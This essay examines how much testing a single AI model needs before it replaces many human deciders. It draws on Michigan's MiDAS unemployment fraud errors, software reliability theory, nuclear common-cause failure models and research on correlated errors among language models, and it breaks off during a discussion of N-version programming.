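# How much to test one AI model that will make millions of decisions

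## From many human deciders to one model

Public agencies, banks and employers now use software for decisions that their staff once made one at a time, such as whether to pay a benefit or grant a loan. Before release, somebody has to judge whether the software errs rarely enough for the job. The methods for judging this come largely from software reliability, a branch of engineering that estimates how often a program will fail in use. Scale makes the judgement harder, because a model that replaces many people repeats the same mistake in every case that triggers it, whereas the people made somewhat different mistakes. Testing that was ample for a tool used at one desk may be far too little once it makes a million decisions.

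### The Michigan fraud findings

On October 1, 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It looked for discrepancies in the records of people who had drawn unemployment benefits, ruled on whether each discrepancy was fraud, and began collecting the money. The agency stopped the automatic fraud rulings in August 2015 and finished reviewing the cases two years later. Reviewers reversed 85 percent, or about 34,000, of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically and nobody had appealed, as the State of Michigan reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

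Michigan Public (2016), in *State review*, reported a 93 percent error rate, but that figure came from a review of only some of the cases. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 34,000. This fits the state's total, although the state counted cases and one person could have several.

According to the State of Michigan, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation, and MiDAS had no way to determine intent. A claimant guilty of fraud owed a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, on top of the overpayment itself.

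What it had were fixed rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Employers reported wages by the quarter. If an employer did not break the total down by week, MiDAS divided it by 13 and assumed equal earnings in every week. Someone who worked through April, lost the job and claimed benefits in June would therefore appear to have been working while claiming. One plaintiff's notice credited her with exactly $733.45 for each of 13 consecutive weeks, and the agency charged her $4,706 for overpayment and $18,824 as a penalty. (She later signed a judgment in bankruptcy admitting fraud, so her case illustrates the method better than it illustrates an innocent victim.)

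Such a discrepancy triggered a questionnaire, which MiDAS often sent to an online account. Because the program went back over six years of claims, many recipients had long since stopped drawing benefits. The program treated anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by mail, as having committed intentional fraud. The form asked why claimants believed they were entitled to benefits, and answering "I needed the money" also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant had denied giving false information on purpose. Reviewers later overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire.

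Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he owed $19,910, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not accept until the end of September 2015 that he had been eligible throughout and had concealed nothing.

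### A benefits agency with one decider

MiDAS combines bad rules, bad notices, and a policy choice about how hard to pursue people. These parts are easier to see in an invented agency. It receives 1,000,000 claims a year, and 1,000 caseworkers decide 1,000 claims each. The agency then replaces all the caseworkers with one model that decides every claim.

Suppose the agency most wants to avoid refusing benefits to someone who is entitled to them. Each such refusal is a *failure*, meaning a single wrong decision of the kind being tested for. Paying someone who is not entitled is also a mistake, but it has different consequences and needs to be counted separately. A *fault* is a lasting defect that can cause failures. If the model spreads quarterly wages evenly over 13 weeks, as MiDAS did, that one fault may cause no failures in a given week or several thousand, depending on who applies.

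The two terms come from work on dependable computing, notably *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. Specialists put a third term, "error", between the two, for a wrong internal state that can lead to a failure (HPI, *Dependable Systems Course*, 2014). In ordinary speech, and in most writing on AI, an error is a wrong answer.

The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that a decision drawn at random from real use is a failure. If the model wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000, p is 0.001, and a year of claims should produce about 1,000 wrongful refusals. This probability depends on the claims the model receives as well as on the model itself. If the model's only fault is the wage-spreading rule, perhaps one claim in 1,000 in an ordinary year comes from an eligible person whom the model refuses because of that rule. Then a large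 factory closes in the middle of a quarter, and its payroll office reports only quarterly totals. The proportion rises to one in 50, so p is now twenty times higher, although the model has not changed.

The *operational profile* changed, meaning the mix of inputs the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability of ordinary software also depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. A test on last year's claims therefore measures p only for last year's claimants.

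*Exposure*, or N, is the number of decisions a model makes before someone finds and fixes its faults. For the agency's model, this could be the full million. If someone finds and fixes the wage fault after three months, that fault's exposure is about 250,000. A single caseworker who misunderstands the wage rules can make that mistake on at most 1,000 claims in a year, and on fewer if a supervisor catches it.

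High exposure also reveals faults that a single user would never meet. Littlewood reproduces data on faults in large IBM systems, grouped by how often each would appear. About a third were in the rarest group, where each fault would appear roughly once in 5,000 years. An office with one machine can ignore such a fault, but if 5,000 offices run the same program, one of them should run into it about once a year, and there may be many faults like it.

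*Verification* is all the evidence gathered before release that a model's errors are rare and mild enough for its planned use. It includes running the model on old claims with known right answers, reading its rules if they are readable, and trying it alongside caseworkers before it decides anything on its own. The acceptable error rate depends on the job. According to Littlewood, the software that helps shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Flight-control software for aircraft may have to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. A benefits agency has no such existing limit and must decide how much harm a wrongful refusal does.

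### Why a spare copy does not help

Suppose each of the 1,000 caseworkers has the same make of desk printer. The rollers wear out at different times, depending on use and luck, so when one printer breaks, a spare will very probably work. A program, by contrast, has its faults from the start, as Littlewood explains, and if it fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. If the agency runs its model on 50 servers, all 50 will refuse the same eligible claimant, so using a second copy to check the first won't catch the mistake.

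Engineers have traditionally called failures like the printer's random and failures like the program's systematic. Littlewood thinks this contrast misleads people into supposing that software needs no statistics. A claim that triggers the fault will always make the program fail, but nobody knows when the next such claim will arrive. Failures therefore still occur at irregular times, and the agency still has to reason in probabilities.

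The printer example also makes the contrast between hardware and software look sharper than it is. A poorly designed roller that corrodes in damp air is a fault in every printer from the day it is made. Some software failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs on the same computer were doing. Many AI models pick their outputs partly at random, so the same claim may pass on one run and fail on the next. The fault is then a higher chance of failure on certain kinds of claims, and every copy of the model has it, even if a claimant gets through by luck on a second attempt.

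### Frequency, coincidence and repair

Whether the agency is better off with the caseworkers or the model depends on how often each makes mistakes, whether the mistakes fall on the same claims or the same kinds of people, and how quickly someone notices and corrects them. These are easy to confuse, but a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could make half as many mistakes as the staff but make them all on claims from seasonal workers, or it could make more mistakes than the staff but the agency could catch them all within a day.

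Agencies usually try to measure how often errors occur, and even this is hard to compare between computers and people. Reviewers in Michigan reversed 85 percent of the findings that the computer had settled, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer began and then passed to an investigator. The investigators' findings were reversed less often, but they may have received different cases. According to the State of Michigan, administrative law judges still reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41 percent of all cases in the year to September 2016, after the automatic fraud rulings had stopped. That figure is not a general human error rate either, because people who appeal are not a random sample of claimants.

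Computer scientists concerned about coinciding failures borrowed the term *monoculture* from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a field of identical crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses it to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms choose job applicants, and each can use either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators rank the applicants independently.

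Assuming independence keeps the mathematics tractable but overstates how independently people decide. Caseworkers train from the same manual, work under the same targets and pick up habits from colleagues. In Michigan, staff who made fraud findings by hand could follow the same decision trees as the program, and many of them seem to have repeated its mistakes. The State of Michigan reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that by May 2017 reviewers had reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had played some part, 72 percent of them because of the practice of averaging wages over a quarter. Staff may have had shared leanings before MiDAS too, since one of the project's contractors recommended automation partly to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

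It is unclear how much of the work MiDAS did alone. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that the agency once estimated that about 14.8 percent of its fraud findings had potentially come from automatic rulings, yet the state's final review classed nearly two thirds of the unappealed cases as settled by computer. Each case passed through several stages, most of which could be completed by either a person or an overnight batch run. The realistic comparison is therefore one of degree, between deciders who share some of their errors and a single model whose errors are all shared across its decisions, and the size of that difference has to be measured.

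A single model is easier to repair than many human deciders. In Michigan, one instruction could stop the automatic findings everywhere, and once a rule was known to be bad, reviewers could pick out whole categories of cases to overturn. Neither would work if a thousand caseworkers had each misread the law in their own way. But someone has to decide to make the repair, and Michigan was slow to do so. The same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records testimony from an agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, that he advised against the fraud decision trees and was ignored. The director had the automatic rulings shut off around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The system had been running for 22 months by then.

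Appeals might have exposed the problem sooner. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court stressed that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a right of appeal before they lost any money, and it held two agency supervisors immune from the suit. But the right to appeal was less useful to people who never saw the notice, and many claimants learned of the accusation only after the deadline had passed.

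Compensating people took far longer than stopping the automated rulings. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement seven years later. By then, a court ruling had excluded everyone whose money the agency had first taken before March 9, 2015. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the Court of Claims approved the deal, which covered about 3,000 people, in late January 2024.

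## How a shared fault changes the spread of harm

Suppose the benefits agency expects both its caseworkers and its model to wrongly refuse 1 percent of claims on average. Over 1,000,000 claims, it should expect 10,000 wrongful refusals from either. The actual totals could still be very different, because the agency does not know beforehand how accurate any particular caseworker or the model will be.

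Suppose each decider, whether a person or a program, has a 99 percent chance of being sound and a 1 percent chance of having misunderstood something basic. Sound deciders get 0.5 percent of claims wrong and the others get 50.5 percent wrong, so the average error rate is exactly 1 percent. No real workforce divides this neatly, but having only two kinds of decider keeps the arithmetic short.

Among 1,000 caseworkers, about ten will have the misunderstanding. Each of those ten wrongly refuses about 505 people, and each of the other 990 wrongly refuses about five. The number with the misunderstanding may be seven one year and fourteen another, and each adds about 500 errors, so the total averages 10,000 and usually lands between 7,000 and 13,000. A single model also averages 10,000 errors, but its actual total is never close to that. It has a 99% chance of making about 5,000 errors, half the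 caseworkers' average, and a 1% chance of making about 505,000.

### Deriving the spread

If each claim scores 1 when the decider gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, the expected score per claim is p, and the expected number of errors in N claims is Np. Correlation between errors doesn't change this number, because expected values add even when errors are related.

The spread behaves differently. Its usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. One claim has a variance of p(1−p). The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of claims, and there are N(N−1) such pairs. If any two errors have correlation ρ, each covariance is ρp(1−p), and so:

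Variance of the number of errors = Np(1−p) + N(N−1)ρp(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the equivalent result for the average across a team of AI agents that answer the same question. The result is exact if every pair of agents has the same correlation and approximate otherwise.

In the agency's case, two claims that go to the same decider share that decider's unknown error rate. The chance that both are decided wrongly is the average of the squared rate. Subtracting p² gives the variance of the rate, 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.002475, and dividing that by p(1−p) = 0.0099 gives ρ = 0.25. For the caseworkers, the formula gives the variance for each person's 1,000 claims, and the total variance is the sum of these 1,000 variances.

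| Arrangement | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error independent | 10,000 | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 caseworkers, drawn separately | 10,000 | about 1,600 | about 4,000 |
| One model | 10,000 | about 50,000 | about 4 |

The last column gives the number of independent deciders, each settling one claim, whose average error would vary as much as the actual group's. Setting the two variances equal gives N/[1+(N−1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give this formula for a decision-maker who consults several experts. It restates a result from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which studied how dependence among sources reduces the value of their information. As N grows, the equivalent number of independent deciders approaches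 1/ρ, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges. If ρ is 0.25, it stays below four however many claims the model decides.

The model's decisions are equivalent to four single decisions only in the variance of their error rate. Four single decisions can produce an error rate of zero, 25 percent or 50 percent, but never the 0.5 percent that the model will most likely have. A high effective number is also not a sign of quality. In Broomell and Budescu's account of how experts form opinions, random noise in each expert's judgement lowers the correlation between experts, so a careless group can look independent.

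Much smaller correlations also matter at this scale. Suppose the agency has narrowed the model's error rate to either 0.5 percent or 1.5 percent, each equally likely. The correlation is then only about 0.0025. Over one caseworker's 1,000 claims, it would nearly double the standard deviation, from about three errors to about six. Over a million claims, it raises the standard deviation from 100 to 5,000. The shared part of the variance exceeds the independent part once N passes roughly 1/ρ, here about 400 claims. Beyond that, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to N instead of to its square root.

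### Where the correlation comes from

The correlation ρ = 0.25 comes from the agency's uncertainty about which kind of model it has, not from one wrongful refusal causing another. Suppose the agency learns for certain that its model is the sound kind, with an error rate of 0.5 percent. If the claims arrive independently, the model's errors are now independent too, and the agency can expect 5,000 of them with a standard deviation of about 70. If it learns that the model is the bad kind, it can expect 505,000 with a standard deviation of 500. Learning either fact removes the correlation without any change to the software.

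The correlation arose because the agency did not know the error rate. For someone who does not know which kind of model is running, the first wrongful refusal raises the chance that the model is bad from 1 percent to just over 50 percent, and the chance that the next claim goes wrong from 1 percent to about 26 percent. Testing before release reduces this uncertainty, which narrows the spread of harm even if the model stays the same. The average harm also falls if the agency then repairs or rejects a bad model. A model that fails half the time has less than one chance in a million of getting 20 randomly chosen old claims all right, so this example would need little testing, but subtler faults are much harder to find.

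Correlation also comes from inputs that shift together, as when the factory closed in the earlier example. Even an agency that understood its model perfectly would not know which months would bring such a closure, and the same rule would apply to every affected claim.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, deliberately produced a shift of this kind in a simulated market. In every round, AI traders saw an asset's true value alongside eight pieces of commentary. When the commentary was generic and mixed, every order they placed pushed the price towards the true value. The researchers then made all eight comments claim that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI traders made up the whole market, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for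 Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap between price and true value rose to five to seven times the baseline. The traders' tendency to act alike, which had made the market more accurate when the information was good, now made it less accurate. The experiment is better evidence that this mechanism exists than of how large its effect would be in practice, because having every comment be false in every round is an extreme condition and each condition had only three runs.

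Errors can also be correlated when the model decides claims from the same person repeatedly. If the million decisions concern 40,000 people who each claim 25 times, and the model treats an unchanged record the same way every time, the standard deviation of the total is about 500 errors, instead of 100 with independent errors, even if the agency knows that the error rate is exactly 1 percent. Correlation changes who is harmed more than it changes the total. About 400 people lose all 25 payments, whereas independent errors would have affected nearly 8,900 people, most of them once.

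Asking the model again does little for those 400, even if its answers are partly random. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation among one model's repeated answers to differences in how hard the questions are. Taking the most common of many answers therefore helps only when the model's usual answer to a question is right.

### When the spread matters

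For some decisions, the agency can ignore the spread of harm. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $2,000, however many other people are refused in the same year. The expected harm is then $20 million under every arrangement in the table. A risk-neutral planner, who cares only about expected harm, has no reason to prefer the caseworkers and should choose the model if its average error rate is even slightly lower.

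A government can come close to risk neutrality if it runs many programmes with unrelated faults, since good luck in one tends to offset bad luck in another. This offsetting fails if the programmes all rely on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect every application that depends on it. It adds that separately developed models may also share weaknesses.

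A risk-averse planner will care about the spread of harm even when harm is proportional to the number of errors. Hammitt and Shlyakhter use a standard definition in which one gamble is more uncertain than another with the same average if it is equivalent to the other plus random noise. Every risk-averse person would prefer the less uncertain gamble. By this definition, the single model is a more uncertain gamble than the caseworkers at the same average error rate, so a risk-averse planner would prefer the caseworkers.

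Even a risk-neutral planner has to consider the spread if harm rises faster than the number of errors. For example, the agency's appeals office might be able to correct 20,000 wrongful refusals a year, each doing one unit of harm if corrected promptly. Beyond 20,000, people wait so long that some lose their homes, and each further refusal does ten units of harm. The chance that the caseworkers' errors reach this limit is below one in a million, so their expected harm is 10,000 units. The sound model does 5,000 units of harm. The bad one does 20,000 units within the office's capacity and another 4,850,000 beyond it. Weighted by the chance of each model, the expected harm is about 53,700 units, more than five times the caseworkers' figure, although the expected number of errors is the same.

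The model would match the caseworkers here only if the chance that it is the bad kind fell from one in 100 to about one in 1,000. The agency can use that figure as the target for its verification. The target depends on the appeals office as much as on the model, and it would be less strict if the office were larger or could overturn a whole category of refusals at once.

An insurer that agreed to pay $2,000 to each person wrongly refused would pay an average of $20 million a year under either arrangement. In the worst 1 percent of years, it would pay an average of about $29 million for the caseworkers' errors and about $1 billion for the model's. The timing of errors can also matter, even if the yearly total is unremarkable. A hospital may cope with two patients wrongly sent to intensive care on each of 20 nights but not have beds for 40 on the same night.

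Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general version of the insurer's problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They consider a fleet of AI agents that share a model. Each agent's harm is the sum of a shared shock and its own error. As the fleet grows, the individual errors average out but the shared shock remains. The average harm in the worst few percent of outcomes therefore stays above the overall average by a fixed amount, however many agents join. Their theorem takes the shared shock as given and their numbers are illustrative, so an agency cannot use the result to estimate how likely a shock is.

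Nagaraj and Lee also borrow a distinction from banking, where provisions cover expected losses and capital covers rarer, larger ones. They argue that no reserve can cover irreversible harm, such as leaked data, and that only prevention works there. A benefits agency, for example, can repay a missed benefit with interest but cannot reverse an eviction.

The worst figures for the single model may well be too high, because an agency that began refusing half of all claims would surely notice. If it found and repaired the fault after a week, the bad model would cause about 14,600 errors over the year instead of 505,000, and the appeals office could handle them all. The model's expected total would then be about 5,100, roughly half the caseworkers' 10,000. A large shared fault is dangerous mainly when nobody recognises it or acts on it, as in Michigan, where the automatic fraud rulings ran for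 22 months. A smaller fault that raises the error rate from 0.5 to 1.5 percent could easily last a year without anyone being negligent.

### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with faults that disable several safeguards at once. A plant may install three emergency pumps where one would be enough. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three should fail together once in a million attempts. But a maintenance crew may have fitted the same wrong part to all three. If the pumps fail together for that reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A risk-assessment handbook from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes several ways to estimate the probability of such failures.

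The *beta factor* model, the simplest, assumes that a share β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group, and that the pump otherwise fails alone. The *multiple Greek letter* model also allows for causes that disable only some of the group. Its β is the chance that a failure's cause disables at least one other pump, and γ is the chance that it disables a third, given that it has disabled a second. The *alpha factor* model uses the fractions of recorded failure events that disabled exactly one pump, exactly two, or all three.

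Suppose engineers have records of 100 such events, of which 95 disabled one pump, three disabled two and two disabled all three. The models then give these results:

| Model | What it needs | Chance that all three pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | failure probability of one pump | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Beta factor | β = 0.05 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Multiple Greek letter | β = 0.05, γ = 0.4 | about 1 in 4,900 |
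| Alpha factor | fractions of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 | about 1 in 4,900 |

The last two agree because they describe the same events with different parameters. The beta factor model gives a higher risk estimate because it counts every shared failure as a failure of all three pumps. Assuming independence causes a much larger error, understating the risk by a factor of about 200. The NRC uses the alpha factor model in its plant models, partly because analysts can calculate its fractions directly from event counts, and it considers the beta factor model useful where data are scarce.

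Data on common-cause events are often scarce. The NRC's database held 341 from 1989 to 2021. A preliminary review found that only about 10 percent involved similar components in different reactor units, so fractions estimated within one system probably overstate the link between units. The handbook also advises against very large groups of components, because operating experience is too limited to estimate how they fail together.

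That makes the alpha factor model a poor fit for a million claims, where it would need a separate fraction for every possible number of simultaneous errors. The *binomial failure rate* model, which the handbook lists without describing, fits the agency's problem better. In it, a shock strikes the whole group and each component then fails independently with some fixed probability, much as errors on separate claims are independent once the AI model's error rate is known.

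The beta factor is useful for the narrower question of whether a second model could catch the first one's mistakes. For two deciders that seldom err, β and ρ are nearly equal. Suppose each model wrongly refuses 1 percent of eligible claimants, and the agency refuses a claim only if both models do. Among a million eligible claimants, independent errors would lead to 100 wrongful refusals. With β at 0.3 there would be about 3,050. With two copies of the same model, β is 1 and there would be 10,000, as many as with one model alone.

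Buying the second model from another supplier does not guarantee a low β. The NRC notes that components from different manufacturers may share a design, and components of different designs can share a part. In 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and steam-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee.

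## How independent people's and models' errors are

The correlations in the benefits agency's example were assumptions. To measure a real one, researchers need several people or models to decide the same cases separately, and they need to know the right answers. They usually know them in studies of AI models but not in studies of judges and doctors. However, the known answers in the AI studies are mostly to exam questions, which are much easier to mark than benefit claims.

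### People deciding the same case

In a Polish exam for future judges, every candidate gets the same criminal file of more than 100 pages and has 390 minutes to write and justify a sentence. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2026) compared the sentences of 232 candidates. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent chose a suspended prison term, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. Two candidates picked at random would choose the same type of sentence only about 39 percent of the time. Even among those who chose prison, the length ranged from a few months to several years.

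Earlier researchers mostly relied on short written descriptions of cases. In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues reported how 208 US federal judges each sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. Uhl objects that a busy judge may spend five minutes on such a description, so carelessness can look like disagreement. The Polish exam avoids this problem because the result affects the candidates' careers, although experienced judges might differ less than beginners.

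Judges on a panel also decide the same case, and their decisions have real consequences. Henrik Sigstad collected more than 2,900 such cases from five legal settings, including the US Supreme Court and the Norwegian Court of Appeals (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026). But panel members can talk to each other before they vote, so their agreement may be weak evidence of how each would have decided alone.

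Doctors disagree too, and much more on some cases than on others. For *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored the same 199 lung-cancer samples for a protein that doctors use to choose a treatment. All three agreed on 124 samples, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the others. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, cites a breast-cancer study in which average agreement on the diagnosis was 94 percent for invasive cancer but 37 percent for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

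None of these figures shows how often people are wrong, or whether they tend to be wrong on the same cases. If two deciders each have error rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that they disagree on a yes-or-no case is 2p(1−p)(1−ρ). If they disagree on a quarter of cases, each could be wrong about 15 percent of the time with independent errors, or about 30 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.4. Someone has to know the right answers to tell which is true.

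A bias that most people share is especially hard to see this way, because people who share it agree with each other. For example, the Michigan staff who averaged quarterly wages by hand would have looked consistent. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022) surveys experiments on whether judges are subject to the same psychological effects as everyone else. To the extent that they are, adding more judges does not cancel the error.

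Forecasting allows a rough estimate of how correlated people's errors are, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. By the effective-number formula, even a very large crowd would then be equivalent to only three to ten independent forecasters.

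The closest real counterpart to the agency's 1,000 caseworkers may be the roughly 1,500 administrative law judges who hear appeals over US Social Security disability benefits. Little is known about how well anyone checks the judges' consistency. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that the Social Security Administration had never evaluated whether its quality reviews worked, despite spending at least $11 million on them in a year.

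### Copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with small markets in which AI agents bet on the answers to questions. Each agent bought shares in the answer it judged correct, and the price served as the group's estimate. In the main experiment, all ten agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The 50 questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one true and one false answer.

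The researchers scored every answer as right or wrong and correlated the agents' scores across questions. The correlation was 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding agents didn't improve accuracy. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single agent.

Making the answers more random reduced the correlation, but too much randomness also reduced accuracy. A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from 71 to 62 percent. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, worked better, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without any measurable loss of accuracy.

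The training method also matters. As a last step, developers often train a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the one people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a much larger one. Accuracy also rose, by ten percentage points in the larger model, so an agency that wanted less similar copies might have to accept a less accurate model.

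Misconceptions are a harsh test of whether copies of a model err independently, because a model that has absorbed a popular falsehood will repeat it. But copies also behave alike on other tasks. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models check facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of answers. Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer reduced their measure of loss by only 0.001 on average.

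*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between repeated estimates of unknown quantities by the same model. Thirty such estimates would be worth about 1.1 independent ones. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question within a single run of the experiment, the remaining errors were practically unrelated. The model's answers varied from one attempt to the next, but around the same wrong number. For some models, the prompt differed between runs, which shifted all the answers in a run together.

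### Whether another company's model helps

Models from different developers make somewhat different mistakes. When Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers, the correlation between models was 0.40, against an average of 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten agents correlated at 0.40 would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 1.4 at 0.68.

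The largest comparison is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who studied more than 350 language models. They did not measure how often two models fail on the same question. They took the questions that both had got wrong, and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard this happened 60 percent of the time, when random picking would have given 33 percent. Among 349 models on another it happened 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random picking. (For 20 models that scored résumés, they instead correlated the gaps between each model's scores and a person's.)

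Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even if different companies had built them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

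However, models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and only the most tempting may still fool a good model. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this with 38 models and ten tests. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and counted only agreement beyond that. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for the maximum, this excess was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the least similar. Models share errors that tempting answers cannot explain, but the raw figures overstate the problem.

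Spiro's study found some of the highest correlations between models' errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 if the event had happened and 0 if not, from the forecast, then correlated the errors for each pair of models. The three correlations were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. They hardly changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

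These numbers are hard to compare with the 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By this measure, two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Some of the correlation must therefore come from events nobody could have foreseen. A fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way.

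Spiro also looked for biases that models and people share. On questions from before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters tended to be most biased on the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence, because it covers only five subject areas and the correlation disappeared in later questions. If the pattern holds, a human reviewer would share some of a model's biases and so be a less independent check on it.

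Ross and colleagues, whose simulated market appeared in the last section, also tested whether capability makes models more alike. Seven models traded in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and true value, then correlated the remainders between models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The remainders were not necessarily errors, since a trader can have good reasons to respond to something other than the price gap. The result is also less certain than 21 separate observations would make it, because the 21 pairs overlap and come from only seven models.

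More capable models aren't always more similar. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two models that did best on 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. An agency would therefore have to test the particular pair it meant to use.

Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on whether a hidden score is above or below a threshold, and they estimate the correlation between models' hidden scores. Their figures therefore have to be converted to correlations between right-or-wrong results before they can be compared with the others. For models from different families, the hidden scores had a correlation of about 0.6. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between right-or-wrong results if both models err 30 percent of the time, almost exactly what Begin and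 colleagues measured, but only about 0.18 if both err 1 percent of the time.

| Study | What it correlates or counts | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Right or wrong on each question | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Li and Hai | Hidden scores behind votes | 1.00 (median) | about 0.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Size and direction of numerical errors | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Spiro | Forecast minus outcome | not measured | 0.74 to 0.82 |
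| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | not measured | 0.42 and 0.60 |

### Several programs for one specification

Engineers tried to make software errors independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, every program runs on every input, and the system uses the output that the majority produce. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a vote among three programs should fail on about three inputs in a million.

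Eckhardt and Lee showed why this is too optimistic. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. Its average over all inputs is p, the ordinary failure probability. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on a given input with probability θ², so over all inputs:

Chance that both programs fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

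The result equals p², the figure for independent failures, only if all the claims are equally hard. The last section used the same arithmetic for a model of unknown quality, but here the claims vary in difficulty.

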